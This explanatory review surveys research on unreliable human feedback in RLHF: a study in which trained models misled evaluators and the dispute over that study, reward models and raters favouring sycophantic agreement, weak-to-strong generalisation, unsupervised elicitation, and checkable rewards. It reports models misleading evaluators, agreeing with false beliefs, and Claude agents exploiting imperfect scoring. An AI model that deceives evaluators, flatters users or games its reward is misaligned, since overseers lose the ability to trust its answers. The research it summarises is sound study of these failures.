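*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the text and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

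The researchers trained one reading model with a reward model based on human judgments of similar arguments, and another with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem, to imitate the simple tests that evaluators tended to write. Evaluators then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which.

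| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptances before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False acceptances after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Increase in percentage points | 24.1 | 23.5 | 18.3 |
| All evaluator errors before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| All evaluator errors after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

False-acceptance rates rose by 50% to 62% relative to their starting values. The share of all answers that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models barely became more accurate. The false-acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. Evaluators also spent about as much time on answers from after training as on answers from before it.

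With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. The researchers counted a confidence of exactly 50% as a rejection, which may have contributed. If about half the answers were right, the factor 1 − a − b was about −0.17, so further training on these evaluators' verdicts would have favoured wrong answers.

The researchers also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

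### The dispute over the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original paper's code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of its result. In the reading task, the reward models were given the question, the two answers and the argument, but never the story. They therefore couldn't check an answer against the text and could reward only how plausible an argument seemed.

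The model in training saw only the beginning of each story. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories contained enough information to answer the questions, and it classified about 88% as insufficient. When they repeated the original training, the model chose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time. In the programming task, roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. Chandna and colleagues thought this might have affected the results but doubted that it explained most of the increase.

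They then reran the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both the model and the reward model the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and instructed the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70%, compared with about 50% after training in the original experiment.

Shortened stories can be only part of the explanation, however. When the critics kept the new model and instructions but cut the stories short again and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the newer model or the new instructions must have made some difference. The critics didn't test these two changes separately or re-run the task-specific or programming experiments. They also didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows how many wrong answers evaluators would have accepted from the corrected model.

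Wen and colleagues replied that they had meant the reward models to be flawed, because they were studying the effects of flawed supervision. They had not instructed the model to deceive people or directly rewarded it for doing so. They said that withholding the story imitated people who don't have time to check a long source, and that shortening texts is common in widely used training software. They acknowledged that where to draw the line between intended and unintended deception is debatable.

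The critics' objection is strong because the paper didn't mention these limits and described its training as standard. The evaluators' error rates did rise for those particular models, but the increase is a poor estimate of RLHF's effect when the reward model can recognise right answers. The original setup is closer to cases where raters can't settle a question even with a search, as with those in GPQA. In such cases, raters' approval may depend mostly on how plausible an answer seems, and the critics also consider the underlying risk plausible.

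### Agreeing with the user

Raters may also reward sycophancy, where an answer agrees with a user's mistaken belief. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) compared answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected them, across 266 misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction higher if it came with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

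Crowd workers, who couldn't look anything up, also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but did so less reliably for harder misconceptions. The researchers had selected especially convincing agreeable answers, so these rates are probably higher than for ordinary ones.

Sharma and colleagues also analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic-HH. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer a rater chose, though raters favoured truthful answers too. Some forms of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2, but using the reward model to pick the highest-scoring of several answers reduced other forms.

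Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a small bias can grow. In a simplified case where all agreeable answers have one reward and all corrections have another, training changes the odds of agreement as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(β × (reward for agreeing − reward for correcting)),

where β measures how strongly training pursues reward. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time and raters prefer the agreeable answer in 55% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference in reward is about 0.2. With β at 10, the model ends up agreeing 65% of the time. If raters had preferred the agreeable answer in only 45% of comparisons, it would end up agreeing just 3% of the time.

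Shapira and colleagues then used public reward models to score agreeable and correct answers. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts that contained a false belief, the agreeable answers scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

Newer evidence suggests that raters have only a weak general preference for agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to examine three sets of human preferences. The table shows, in percentage points, how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

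| User's claim | Anthropic-HH | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, because raters should prefer an answer that confirms a true claim. But a model may learn from such cases that agreement in general earns approval. The 23-point gap in Chatbot Arena is harder to justify, and the figures for Community Alignment show that it isn't inevitable. Sycophancy also has causes other than raters' labels. Across 14 models, adding a matching user profile just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points without further training.

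Developers could also adjust for what raters know. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* changes the Bradley–Terry formula to reflect how likely a rater's choice is to match their true preferences. In its test, the resulting reward models gave more weight to factual accuracy. The method needs a good estimate of what each rater knows, which may be hard to get for unfamiliar subjects.

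### Learning from a weaker teacher

A strong model trained on flawed labels doesn't always copy their mistakes. In weak-to-strong generalisation, researchers train a strong model on labels from a weaker one, which stands in for people supervising an AI more knowledgeable than they are. Collin Burns and colleagues showed in 2023 that the strong model can outperform the weaker one. If the strong model can already partly tell right answers from wrong ones, mostly correct labels may be enough to bring out that ability.

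Researchers usually report the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with gold labels − teacher's accuracy).

If the teacher is 60% accurate, the student reaches 81%, and training on gold labels would give 90%, the student has recovered 21 of the 30 percentage points between the teacher and gold-label training, or 70% of the gap.

Results vary widely between tasks. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), an established method recovered 61% of the gap on one set of questions, 27% on another and −11% on a third, where the student did worse than its teacher. Using the weak labels more selectively raised these results to 65%, 35% and 15%. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that students often did worse than their teachers when the test data differed from the training data.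 Combining several weak teachers and giving more weight to the accurate ones helped.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports a much larger gain on a chat dataset. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in seven days, and a team of Claude agents reached 97% after five more days and 800 combined hours. The teacher and student were both small models. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results then disappeared in production. Anthropic also found that the agents had exploited the imperfect scoring in ways it had not anticipated.

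The gap that usually remains fits the difference between random and systematic errors. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites theoretical work suggesting that students inherit their teachers' systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data lets them correct those mistakes. Human mistakes may be easier or harder to learn than a small model's. Measuring how much of the gap is recovered requires gold labels, which developers won't have for the questions where they need this method most.

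### Labels from the model itself

Unsupervised elicitation tries to avoid the need for outside labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, Internal Coherence Maximization. Several of the researchers behind the disputed RLHF experiment helped develop it. The method starts with a few random labels and adds or revises one at a time, searching for a set in which the model can predict each label from the others and no labels contradict each other. For example, two different answers to the same sum can't both be labeled correct.

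Models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on gold labels in tests of common misconceptions and mathematical solutions. In a third test, on choosing the more helpful and harmless of two answers, they did better than models trained on crowd workers' labels. Each training example in that test had only one human label, while the gold labels for testing came from a majority of four people. The method also matched gold labels at telling which of two blog posts a man had written, with 80% accuracy compared with 60% for people.

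The researchers then used the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's own human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. Another of Anthropic's reward models scored both assistants, so this comparison doesn't directly measure how often the assistant was right.

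Consistent labels may reflect something other than truth. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing, because the model had no way to discover that preference. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) found that every method it tested became less accurate when the data contained another feature that stood out more than truth. The researchers suspect that sycophancy is especially distracting because it stands out more to models than features such as punctuation do. A developer who used the method to avoid raters' preference for agreement might therefore still end up with labels that track agreement.

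### Answers a machine can check

For some questions, a computer can check the answer without relying on anyone's opinion. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Developers can use the checker to reward a model for valid proofs, even ones no rater could follow.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. If someone leaves out a condition when translating a theorem into Lean, the checker may accept a valid proof of the wrong claim. But reading a statement is usually much easier than checking a long proof.

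Other automatic checks are less strict. Software tests cover only some of a program's possible inputs, so a faulty program can pass them all. Comparing an answer with a key can also reject a right answer in an unfamiliar form. Plesner and colleagues give the example of 1/e² − 1/6, which equals (6 − e²)/(6e²) but would not match it in a simple text comparison. Automatic checks can therefore have systematic errors of their own, and a model can learn to exploit them.

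Computers can only partly check answers in law and finance, and developers often use rubrics and AI judges in these fields. A computer can confirm that a cited case exists, but not that a court would find the argument convincing. It can check the arithmetic in a treatment plan, but not whether the treatment suits a particular patient. No mechanical test can show whether a summary represents its source fairly, a historical explanation is sound or a research proposal is worth pursuing. A forecast can eventually be checked against events, but often too late to help train the model that made it.
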